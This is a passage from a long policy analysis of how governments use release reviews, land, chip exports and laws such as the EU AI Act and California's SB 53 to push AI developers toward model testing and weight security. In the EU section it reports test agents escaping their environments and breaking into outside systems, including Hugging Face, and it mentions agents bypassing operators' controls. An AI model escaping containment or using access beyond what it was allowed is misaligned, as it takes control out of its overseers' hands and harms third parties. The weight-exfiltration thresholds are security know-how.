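OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, while Fable was still switched off. Its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that the company had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities, and that "at their request" it was starting with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Quartz puts the number of partners at roughly 20. OpenAI added that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users and from people defending computer systems.

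The model went on general release on 9 July, 13 days later, after the administration approved it. Sam Altman said that Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross had been involved. He described a "collaborative back and forth" in which reviewers raised concerns and OpenAI resolved them. CAISI did the technical evaluation, but the people Altman named were senior political appointees.

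OpenAI's statement is good evidence that officials have delayed a release, since the company had no obvious reason to invent a request it disliked. The length of the delay is less certain. It was 13 days if OpenAI would otherwise have released the model to everyone on 26 June, and shorter if it would have begun with a preview anyway, as developers often do.

No published order compelled OpenAI to agree, but the Fable suspension had just shown what might happen to a company that released a model before officials were satisfied. Two weeks of limited sales would do little harm compared with a suspension. OpenAI was also talking to the administration about a possible government shareholding. By punishing one developer, the government had raised "penalties avoided" in the first section's comparison for every leading developer, without spending anything on purchases.

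Altman also gave a commercial reason. He told CNBC that a company that wants broad access to a powerful model needs to be confident in its safety claims, "because otherwise the world is going to get uncomfortable very fast". Government approval may reassure customers, but it is worth less to them if they can't see what officials tested.

### An unpublished framework and a quieter CAISI

On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the voluntary framework required by the June order. An official said the agencies had met their deadline and were discussing next steps, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026). The next day, Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House had not disclosed the document, the measures testers would use, or when companies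 would start. More than a month later, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had still not released the text, even as concern about the threats from AI grew.

It was also unclear which companies had joined. In late August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the participants (DiMolfetta 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker 2026) reports that lawmakers attacked the administration's approach as "ad-hoc", while technology companies offered ideas that would preserve their federal contracts. A developer may volunteer for testing partly to protect its sales to the government, in which case government purchases can help to obtain access even though no contract requires it.

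CAISI, the civilian agency with the most testing experience, was meanwhile weakening. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) says the centre had $10 million a year and no permanent head. The administration hired one director in April and fired him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. The centre stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular AI systems, and Congress began asking why in August.

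By the autumn the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after the president directed agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". It still publishes general advice. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten voluntary practices that the centre wrote with the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that protects government networks, for dealing with AI agents that bypass their operators' controls during training or testing. For example, a developer should confirm that it has contained the agents before letting them resume work, and notify the government. This guidance may help developers avoid accidents, but customers can't use it to compare models.

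Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that political appointees will soften findings that embarrass the industry. Others think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, and a centre with more money but less freedom to publish would help officials more than anyone else.

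### Washington's request to test before the British

In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. Koopman (2026) relayed Politico's story about the request in *White House tells AI giants to hold models back*, published on 25 September in City AM, a London business newspaper. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* says Politico's sources traced the request to the National Cyber Director's office. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* says a British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg. The evidence that the administration made the request is fairly strong, although it rests on unnamed officials.

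The request concerned the order in which the two governments saw a model, although some headlines made it sound like a ban on British testing. A senior American official said the White House wanted to review models and secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. He said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out", because the developers were American companies. Securing systems first is sensible if a model can find flaws that nobody has repaired. But Britain runs much of the same software, so its systems stay exposed for longer if its testers have to wait.

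The request's effect on the two companies is harder to establish. UK AISI did not receive Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, which the company said was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, had told a parliamentary committee this in a letter earlier in September, so the institute lacked access before the press reports appeared. He also wrote that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

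The White House reversed its position in October after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, according to a *Telegraph* report repeated in LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. If the report is right, the restriction lasted only weeks. But it showed the weakness of access that depends on developers' consent. UK AISI's bigger budget and good relations with the developers could not protect its access from a request by their own government, which could hurt them far more than Britain could.

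### Secret criteria and the NSA's double role

There are good reasons to keep parts of a cyber test secret. Some test problems may involve real flaws in software still in use, so publishing them would help attackers. Publishing the threshold could also show foreign intelligence services which capabilities worry the NSA and, by implication, which ones it thinks it can handle. If developers knew the questions, they might train their models on the answers, deliberately or by accident, and the scores would then mean little. In July, the Commerce Department's standards institute, which houses CAISSI, started a separate testing programme that evaluates models on "sequestered" data.

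Keeping results secret may make developers more willing to take part, because a published bad result could send customers to a competitor. But secrecy also prevents developers from advertising good results, so a company that has spent heavily on safeguards gains less from the test than it would from a public ranking.

These reasons justify keeping the test questions and detailed results secret. They are much weaker grounds for secrecy about how an organisation qualifies as a trusted partner, or what a developer can do if it thinks officials have made a mistake. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan Liu, points out that the order contains no criteria for trusted partners. A bank that officials leave out cannot tell whether they judged it insecure or preferred a competitor.

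Liu's other objection is that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. If the benchmark is poor, a dangerous model could pass below the threshold or a harmless one could lose weeks of sales, and nobody outside a small group of officials could notice. The order requires the director to consult colleagues, but they all work for the same president. The NSA also breaks into foreign computers, so it has its own use for an unreleased model that is good at hacking. The order provides for rules on use, which could address this if they are strict, but the public can't read them.

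The NSA still has a strong claim to do the testing, since few other organisations have as many skilled hackers with security clearances. Liu would leave the final decision with cleared agencies but add an intermediate check by outside assessors, modelled on FedRAMP. The assessors would be federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. The Commerce Department's standards institute would publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does.

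The assessors already have secure buildings, cleared staff and contracts with the Pentagon, but they would still add time to a process that allows at most 30 days. Unlike the auditors that the Accord's signatories have agreed to hire, they would not depend on developers' money. But they already work for the agencies that run the benchmark, so they would be less independent of the NSA than of the developers.

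## Land, power, chips and secrets as conditions for cooperation, 2024–2026

Government testers depended on developers' consent, but the US government can attach conditions to the land, permits, chip export licences and classified intelligence that developers need. The Biden administration attached conditions to land and chips in January 2025, and within seven months the Trump administration had abandoned almost all of those conditions.

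### Federal sites for data centres

A data centre for training frontier models can use as much electricity as a city, and a developer may wait years for permits and a grid connection. To shorten that wait, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), an order President Biden signed six days before he left office, directed the Pentagon and the Energy Department to look for at least three sites each on their own land and lease them to private companies. Officials were to choose the winning bids by 30 June 2025 and try to issue every construction permit by the end of that year. The data centres could then run at full capacity by the end of 2027.

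The leases were to require all three kinds of security work in return. A company would have to follow government standards for cyber, supply-chain and physical security, including standards for protecting "AI model weights" developed, used or stored at the site. It would have to sign a memorandum with the AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, "to facilitate collaborative research and evaluations" on the models there. It would also have to give the government access to those models for national security work, on terms no worse than market rates. Officials could require the company to limit the role of particular investors on national security grounds.

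The testing clause was weaker than the security clause. It committed companies to help with evaluations but set no standard that a model had to pass and gave officials no power to delay a release. However, it covered any model that a company ran or stored at the site, including models trained elsewhere. A developer that served even some customers from a federal site would therefore have brought its main product under the agreement.

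Companies would have had to pay market rent for the sites, cover the costs of environmental reviews and new power lines, and arrange enough new clean electricity to match the data centre's use hour by hour. The main reward was therefore the time saved, as it is with the priority review vouchers that drug companies receive.

President Trump revoked the order on 23 July 2025, after 190 days and before officials had leased any of the sites. Its replacement, the White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), also offers federal land, and adds faster environmental reviews and financial support such as loans, grants and tax incentives. A project can qualify if its sponsor commits at least $500 million or it adds more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand. The new order does not require anyone to test a model or protect its weights. It mentions security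 conditions only for leases on military bases, where they seem to concern the base's safety.

The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) criticised the previous order for "pages of DEI and climate requirements" (DEI is diversity, equity and inclusion). But Trump revoked that whole order, including its testing and security conditions as well as its clean-power rules. The Energy Department can still write conditions into individual leases. The day after the new order, the department chose the Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina as sites for data centres. All four have long histories of nuclear work, which should make them easier to guard than an ordinary industrial estate.

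### How the diffusion rule traded chips for security

The Biden administration's other bargain, which became known as the AI diffusion rule, concerned computing power abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, described it in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025). The rule divided the world into three groups. Close allies could buy advanced AI chips almost freely, while China and other countries under an American arms embargo could buy none. Countries in between, including India, Poland and the United Arab Emirates, each received a national allowance.

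A company that met detailed security conditions could become a "validated end user", exempt from the national allowance. According to Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025), a law firm's guide for such companies, one validated company in a middle-tier country could obtain more than six times the computing power allowed for the whole country. A company without this status had to race other importers for a share of the allowance.

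American companies could obtain a single authorisation to build in most of the world, but the rule limited how much computing power they could move abroad. A company with a million controlled chips of equal power had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States and at least 750,000 in the United States and its close allies combined. It could put no more than 70,000 in any one country outside that group.

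The Code of Federal Regulations' *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines* required certified data centres to meet FedRAMP's "High" standard, and independent assessors had to confirm this every year. Server rooms could not have windows. A company needed either roving guards or alarms with a 15-minute response time, and it had to vet staff for ties to China and other embargoed countries. It also had to keep the weights of the most advanced models on machines that no other organisation used.

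To prevent slow theft of model weights, one condition required companies to work out how fast each connection to the weights needed to send data, then block anything faster. If a connection could still leak all the weights within six months at its permitted speed, it could accept only a narrow set of requests, such as questions to the model. For a model with one terabyte of weights, that threshold is about 64 kilobytes a second. A popular chatbot sends out more text than that, so its operator would have had to make sure that the connection carried answers and not pieces of the model.

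The rule was much more precise about security than the order on federal land, but it did not require tests for dangerous capabilities. Its control on weights applied only to models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, and only when a company exported the weights or moved them between holders abroad. It exempted models with published weights, so a developer could legally avoid the conditions by publishing, although that would have meant giving away its product.

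### A rule that stayed on the books without enforcement

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the AI Diffusion Framework (Kirkland & Ellis, *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework*, 2025). The Bureau of Industry and Security said the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The second objection was serious, since Poland is an American military ally but the rule gave it less access to chips than other allies.

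Companies that sell chips and AI services welcomed the change. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) quotes Sam Altman's testimony that "winning diffusion instead of stopping diffusion" seemed the right approach, though he added that this did not mean having no guardrails. Lisa Su, chief executive of the chipmaker AMD, told Congress she was happy to see the rule go and wanted simple rules that would let allies use American technology while protecting it.

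The withdrawal was legally incomplete because the Commerce Department had only told its staff not to enforce the rule. In May 2026 GAO decided that this instruction was itself a rule, which the department should have sent to Congress before it took effect. The law firm Pillsbury concluded that the diffusion rule was still law and advised exporters to consider the risk, since the government has five years to bring a case. The department did not formally rescind the diffusion rule until November 2026, so its security standard for exported model weights remained binding for a year and a half while officials were under orders not to enforce it.

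### What later chip approvals asked for

American officials had bargained with chips before the diffusion rule. Silicon UK's *US Moves To Facilitate AI Chip Shipments To Middle East* describes an earlier Commerce Department programme for foreign data centres. Applicants had to disclose their customers and cybersecurity measures and let American officials inspect their sites. G42, an Emirati AI company that had worked with the Chinese supplier Huawei, agreed in 2024 to use American technology instead as part of a $1.5 billion investment deal with Microsoft. The investment gave G42 a reason to switch, and the company could hardly have expected a steady supply of the best American chips while it stayed close to Huawei.

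Since May 2025 the Trump administration has used chip approvals mainly to keep computing power away from China and to attract investment. In January 2026 it agreed to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case. According to the Federal Register, the exporter must certify that the buyer has adequate security procedures and that an independent laboratory in the United States will test the chip's performance. The test does not cover any AI model that the buyer will run on the chip.

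In March the Commerce Department withdrew a draft rule that would have required American approval for AI chip exports anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). The draft would have linked some approvals to inspections, promises from foreign governments and investment in the United States. Tom's Hardware adds that Gulf buyers reportedly already had to match their chip purchases with investment in the United States. Buyers will accept only so many conditions for access, so a government that demands investment can demand less on security.

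The United States eased export controls on the UAE in July 2026. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) says that officials cited the UAE's military partnership with the United States and its commitments to protect sensitive American technology. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026) lists eight American companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, that can now receive advanced chips there without individual licences. The article mentions no requirement that these companies submit models for testing or protect model weights. G42 can also receive chips without individual licences for 270 days, after which it must become a "U.S. company" or apply for approval. Anthropic is not on the list, but this may not be a punishment, because it rents computing power from Amazon and Google, which are both listed.

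Since 19 November 2026, the rule that replaced the diffusion rule has required a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that provides Chinese companies with more computing power than about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Suppliers must find out who the data centre's customers are, and if it refuses to say, the government presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out that the rule can also affect chips installed long ago if the data centre later rents them to a Chinese company.

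Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that the new rule removes both the control on model weights and the programme for validated data centres. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. American companies in those countries are exempt but must report every month, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Officials therefore learn more about who uses the computing power, but the rule no longer sets out how a developer should protect its models.

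| Measure | What companies could gain | Model testing | Protection of weights | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden land order, January 2025 | Federal sites, faster permits | Agreement to help with evaluations | Government standards | Revoked July 2025 |
| Diffusion rule, January 2025 | Chips and data centres abroad | None | Detailed conditions | Unenforced from May 2025, rescinded November 2026 |
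| Trump land order, July 2025 | Federal sites, faster permits, finance | None | None | Replaced the Biden order |
| UAE rule, July 2026 | Chips without individual licences | None listed | None listed for American companies | Approved list, with a time limit for G42 |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Chips for data centres abroad | None | Earlier control removed | Checks on customers |

### Security levels and the state's secrets

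To ask for better security, a government needs a way to say how much it wants. Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND report, proposed a scale based on the attacker that a developer could probably stop:

- **SL1:** amateurs
- **SL2:** skilled individuals and small groups looking for easy targets
- **SL3:** criminal gangs and disloyal insiders
- **SL4:** routine operations by leading state hacking agencies
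- **SL5:** the top-priority operations of the most capable states

The difference between the last two levels is large. RAND's SL5 attacker could have 1,000 experts, years to work and a budget of up to $1 billion. It might use methods well ahead of public knowledge, bribe or threaten employees, and tamper with equipment before delivery. The RAND researchers thought a developer would probably need help from the national security agencies to reach SL5. A company can buy better locks and isolate its computers, but it has no intelligence service to warn it of secret attack methods or a spy on its staff.

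The Biden and Trump administrations have both offered developers some help with security. In October 2024 a Biden memorandum on AI and national security directed agencies to give developers timely warnings about hacking and foreign espionage. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a centre to share information about AI security threats and for new standards for high-security data centres. It also told defence and intelligence agencies to work with developers against hackers and insiders. These instructions to officials did not entitle any particular developer to a briefing.

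Clearances take longer to arrange than briefings. Anthropic's took 18 months, long enough for a developer to release several new models. Early access under Executive Order 14409 is a related reward, but it goes to trusted partners rather than the developer.

Threatening to withhold secrets is a poor way to make a developer cooperate. If officials refuse to warn an uncooperative developer about a spy, its weights become easier to steal, which is what officials wanted to prevent. Withholding land or chips, by contrast, does not make the developer's existing models less secure.

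### A site in exchange for testing and SL4

Suppose a developer wants to build a large data centre, which would cost the same to build on private land or a federal site. It would have to wait three years for power on private land but could have it in two on the federal site. Each month of operation is worth $100 million in profit. In exchange for the federal site, the developer must raise its security from SL3 to SL4 and let government testers examine two new models a year for five years. All the figures in this example are invented.

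| Effect on the developer | $ million |
|---|---:|
| Profit from opening 12 months earlier | +1,200 |
| Extra cost of SL4 security | −500 |
| Staff time and delays for testing ten models | −500 |
| **Net gain** | **+200** |

The developer accepts by a narrow margin, because the bargain is worthwhile only if the federal site saves more than ten months. If late power could eliminate the whole advantage, the developer would accept only if it thought an on-time start was at least 83 per cent likely. Another country could outbid the United States while saving the developer less time. A foreign site that saved six months and had no conditions would be worth $600 million, three times the American offer.

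The government also has to consider timing, because officials would find it hard to shut down a running data centre over a missed security deadline. They could keep some influence by supplying the power in stages, with the first 100 megawatts at the start and the rest once independent assessors confirm that the company has reached SL4. Milestones of this kind worked for NASA's cargo programme. The lease should also cover every copy of the weights, because a developer could train a model at the secure site and then serve customers from a less secure site.

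SL5 would require a different contract because the developer could not promise to reach it alone. The government would have to commit cleared staff, secure equipment and intelligence, and accept part of the blame if a theft succeeded.

### Private land, foreign sites and changes of government

Developers can avoid conditions on federal land by building elsewhere. Trump's 2025 order makes this easier by also directing the Environmental Protection Agency to help speed up permits on non-federal land. A company that can get faster permits anywhere has less reason to accept testing in exchange for a government site. The Biden order would have had the same problem to a lesser degree, since a developer could have rejected its clean-power rules and rented from a private landlord.

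Building abroad is harder without Washington's agreement, because many foreign data centres need American approval to obtain advanced chips. But the administration has already given most leading developers this approval for the UAE. It could still ask for security commitments when companies seek approval for other countries, although a company it refused could expand at home instead.

The biggest weakness of this approach so far has been a change of president. A developer that began upgrading its data centres in January 2025 to meet the diffusion rule would have learned in May that it no longer had to, while competitors that waited would have saved the money. Developers now have reason to wait the next time officials promise chips or land in exchange for expensive security work. A signed lease would last longer than an executive order, because revoking the order would not by itself cancel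 the lease. However, the Biden administration ran out of time to sign any leases.

The new chip rule may not last either. The Treasury and the National Security Council produced it, which WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes as a sign of disagreement within the government. The firm also notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security used to say its rules did not cover renting out computing power, and had asked Congress for a new law that would. A company challenging the rule in court could cite that history.

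Developers cannot easily replace power and advanced chips. When the US government allowed limited chip sales to China, it required exporters to certify that American customers had enough supply, so officials evidently thought the chips could run short. Large grid connections are also scarce, and a private landlord cannot create one. A government that offers power or chips can therefore ask for a lot in return, as the US government did in January 2025.

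Chip controls have a wider reach than land because no private seller can offer a lawful substitute for an export licence. But they affect only a developer's computing power abroad, and even the diffusion rule would have kept at least half of an American company's chips at home. The government would need a domestic law to attach testing and security conditions to the chips developers use in the United States.

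## Laws that require testing and security, 2023–2026

A legislature can require testing and security from any developer that sells in its territory, even one that sells nothing to the government. A developer can build its data centres elsewhere, but it cannot replace the customers it would lose by leaving the European market. The European Union has gone furthest with this approach. American states have passed narrower laws, which the Trump administration wants to override, and China sets conditions on market entry mainly to control the content that chatbots produce.

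### Duties under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 (reproduced in full by ETO, a Georgetown University research project) covers companies that place AI models on the European market, even if they are based elsewhere. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm to public health, safety, security or fundamental rights. The Act presumes a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's reporting order.

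According to the text in activemind.legal's *Article 55* and the Act's other provisions, the developer of such a model must:

- evaluate it with up-to-date methods, including tests in which people try to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce the systemic risks it poses in the EU
- report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, "without undue delay"
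- give the model and the computers it runs on adequate protection against cyberattack

The European Commission's *Recital 114* explains that developers should do the evaluations before the model first goes on the market, either themselves or through outside testers. No official has to approve the results. The Act therefore requires less scrutiny before launch than UK AISI gives the models it receives, but developers can't opt out of it as Meta did with CAISI.

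These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. The Commission had to wait another year before it could enforce them.

### The Code of Practice and who signed it

The term "adequate protection" is vague, so the Commission had independent experts write a Code of Practice, which it published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Developers may rely on the Code to show that they comply with the Act, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Those that do not sign must still comply and find another way to show it.

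The Code's safety and security chapter requires a developer to write a framework for judging whether a model's risks are acceptable, and to send the AI Office a report on each new model. The developer must normally bring in qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched for evaluators and found none. It must also set a security goal that covers non-state outside attackers and disloyal insiders. That goal is roughly SL3 on RAND's scale, well below the level needed to protect against the best state hackers.

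Commitment 8 of the Code covers who inside the company is responsible for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four jobs that a developer must assign: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. The people assigned to them must have enough staff, money, information and computing power.

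Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole Code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, but Meta must still comply with the Act itself.

### Military systems and unreleased models

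The Act does not apply to AI systems that companies sell, or governments use, exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Member states wanted this exclusion because the EU treaties leave national security to them. Because of the word "exclusively", a developer that sells a model to the public can't escape the Act by also selling it to an army, but a separate version built only for a defence ministry would probably be exempt. The weights of that version might be nearly identical to those of the public one, and just as useful to someone who stole them.

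The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, though not tests in real-world conditions. Events in the summer of 2026 showed how much this exemption might cover. During an OpenAI test of hacking skill in July, an agent escaped from its environment through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then checked more than 140,000 of its own test runs. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that the company found three cases in which Claude models had entered other organisations' systems because a configuration error had left the test environments connected to the internet.

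OpenAI attributed the Hugging Face attack mainly to an unreleased internal research model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. If the Act's duties begin only when a model goes on the market, they did not apply to that model. A Commission official argued that the Act can apply when a model breaks out and affects the EU market, but many lawyers disagree. MLex (2026) reports that legislators and legal experts are asking whether the law needs an update.

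Under the European Commission's guidelines, summarised in its *General FAQ*, a model can also count as being on the market when a company uses it in internal processes that are essential to a product it sells to others. A developer that relied on an unreleased model to run a service for European customers might therefore be covered. A model used only for experiments would still not be covered, and some of the most capable models spend months at that stage.

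### What the Commission can do, and its first requests

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had four main powers over developers of general-purpose models. The European Commission's online edition of the Act sets them out:

- Under *Article 91*, it can request information, which the developer "shall supply".
- Under *Article 92*, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access to the model, including its source code.
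- Under *Article 93*, it can tell a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.
- Under *Article 101*, it can impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission can evaluate a model if the information it has gathered is insufficient or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. Before it demands access or orders a change, it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. A separate regulation, which took effect on 10 August, covers how developers must provide access and lets them respond to preliminary findings before they are fined, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

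Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. (A law firm's article, Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, gives the date as 29 August, but the press had reported the requests by 26 August.) One set went to some developers of the most advanced models. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the Commission wanted to know how these developers stopped "humans or AI" from stealing a model. The Commission also asked how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitored the use of released models. The Pentagon's disclosed contracts of 2025 apparently left these questions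 out.

It is less clear how binding the letters were. They were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq's article, requests under the Act are legally binding, but a company supplying an AI system does not have to answer a simple one, although the Commission can fine it for a misleading reply. Article 91 has no such exception for model developers. According to Euractiv, a developer that ignores a first request receives a second, and risks a fine only if it ignores that one too. Developers therefore had a duty to answer the first letters but faced no immediate penalty for not replying.

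OpenAI and Anthropic later received requests about the summer's incidents. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily and that the AI Office had judged them insufficient. Virkkunen confirmed in Dublin on 14 October that the office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring, but did not name the recipients. The Commission also called a special meeting of its scientific advisers on 9 October about models that escape control (European Commission, *AI scientific panel*). By mid-October, the Commission had found no breach and imposed no penalty.

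### How large a fine could be

In May 2026 Anthropic had a revenue run rate of $47 billion. Three per cent of that is $1.41 billion, about seven times the $200 million ceiling of its Pentagon agreement. By this measure, a legislature that buys nothing from Anthropic can threaten it with a larger loss than the Pentagon could by cancelling the agreement.

The calculation is only an illustration, because it uses a run rate, whereas the Commission would use turnover in the preceding financial year. Anthropic's run rate was reportedly $9 billion at the end of 2025, and its sales had been growing, so its turnover for that year was presumably lower. That would put the maximum fine in 2026 below $270 million. For a developer growing this fast, the maximum fine is always based on turnover from when the company was much smaller.

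If the chance of a $1.41 billion fine were one in ten, its expected cost would be $141 million, so a safety programme that cost more might not seem worthwhile just to avoid the fine. An order to withdraw the product from the European market is a bigger threat. If Europe accounted for 20 per cent of a $47 billion turnover (an invented share), losing six months of European sales would cost $4.7 billion, more than three times the maximum fine. But the Commission would find that order much harder to give, because European businesses would lose the product too.

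### California, New York and Illinois

Most of the leading American developers are based in California, whose legislature first tried to regulate them strictly. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required annual outside audits. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder law. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing "catastrophic" risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Developers write their own frameworks, so one with a weak framework can still comply by following it.

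New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law. She negotiated the maximum penalty down from $10 million in the version legislators first passed to $1 million, and from $30 million to $3 million for a repeat violation.

| | EU AI Act and Code | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
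| Who is covered | Models presumed to pose systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations | Models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only if revenue exceeds $500 million | Much the same as California |
| Testing | Evaluation before release | Assessment of catastrophic risk, with a published summary | Much the same as California |
| Protection of weights | Adequate cybersecurity, with a security goal under the Code | Published practices for securing unreleased weights | Much the same as California |
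| Outside assessment | Usually required under the Code | Developer discloses any use of outsiders | No annual audit |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | Under the Code, 5 days for a cybersecurity breach | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| In force | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

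Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, revives the idea of an annual third-party audit. A Chinese legal commentary, Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), notes that a company can fall under the Illinois law by developing a model, not only by deploying one, and that California counts retraining towards its computing threshold. The main disclosure duties still begin at deployment, but annual audits, or a duty to assess the risks of models used inside the company, can cover some of the unreleased models that the EU may miss because of its exemption.

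The American penalties are tiny for these companies. One million dollars is about 0.002 per cent of Anthropic's annualized revenue in May 2026. California's law, SB 53, probably depends more on publicity, protection for employees who report dangers, and the risk that a developer will be easier to sue if it breaks its promises. Anthropic endorsed the law before Newsom signed it. Anthropic already published a safety framework, so the law required little change from it and obliged its competitors to publish frameworks too.

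### The federal attempt to displace state laws

Many technology companies complained that they would soon face fifty different sets of rules. The complaint is somewhat reasonable for a small company, although the three state laws are aimed at a handful of large ones and New York copied much of California's. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban.

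In December 2025 President Trump tried to limit state AI laws without Congress by signing an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. The order also directed the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered burdensome and to withhold some broadband money from states that had them. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a law that would override many state rules, and later bills included the idea.

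An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Courts can strike one down if, for example, it conflicts with a federal statute or burdens interstate trade too heavily, but SB 53 had no federal statute on frontier safety to conflict with. California's requirements therefore stayed in force. The attempt still affected developers' incentives, because a company that expected Congress to override the state laws had a reason to delay expensive work, as with the diffusion rule.

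### China's tests before public launch

China requires official clearance before launch, unlike the EU or any American state. Since August 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public a generative AI service that can influence opinion has had to complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. The rules exempt research and services not open to the public in mainland China.

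A 2024 technical standard describes the test. The company prepares at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, from subversion to discrimination and copyright infringement. Testers put at least 1,000 of them to the model, and 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a second set of questions, which it should not answer. It may refuse no more than 5 per cent of a third set, on sensitive subjects that it should answer, so a company can't pass by making its model refuse everything.

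The requirement delayed products at first but did not stop the industry. Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 and opened it to the general public only on 31 August, after officials had approved it. By the end of 2024, the regulator had registered 302 services.

China has made testing a condition of market entry for hundreds of products, but the tests are mostly about content, so they do not show that a state could require the same for dangerous capabilities. Writing a list of questions with acceptable answers is much easier than designing a test of whether a model can break into a power grid. The requirement also applies only to companies that want to enter the market, which excludes OpenAI and Anthropic because they do not offer their services in mainland China.

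### Whether developers changed what they did

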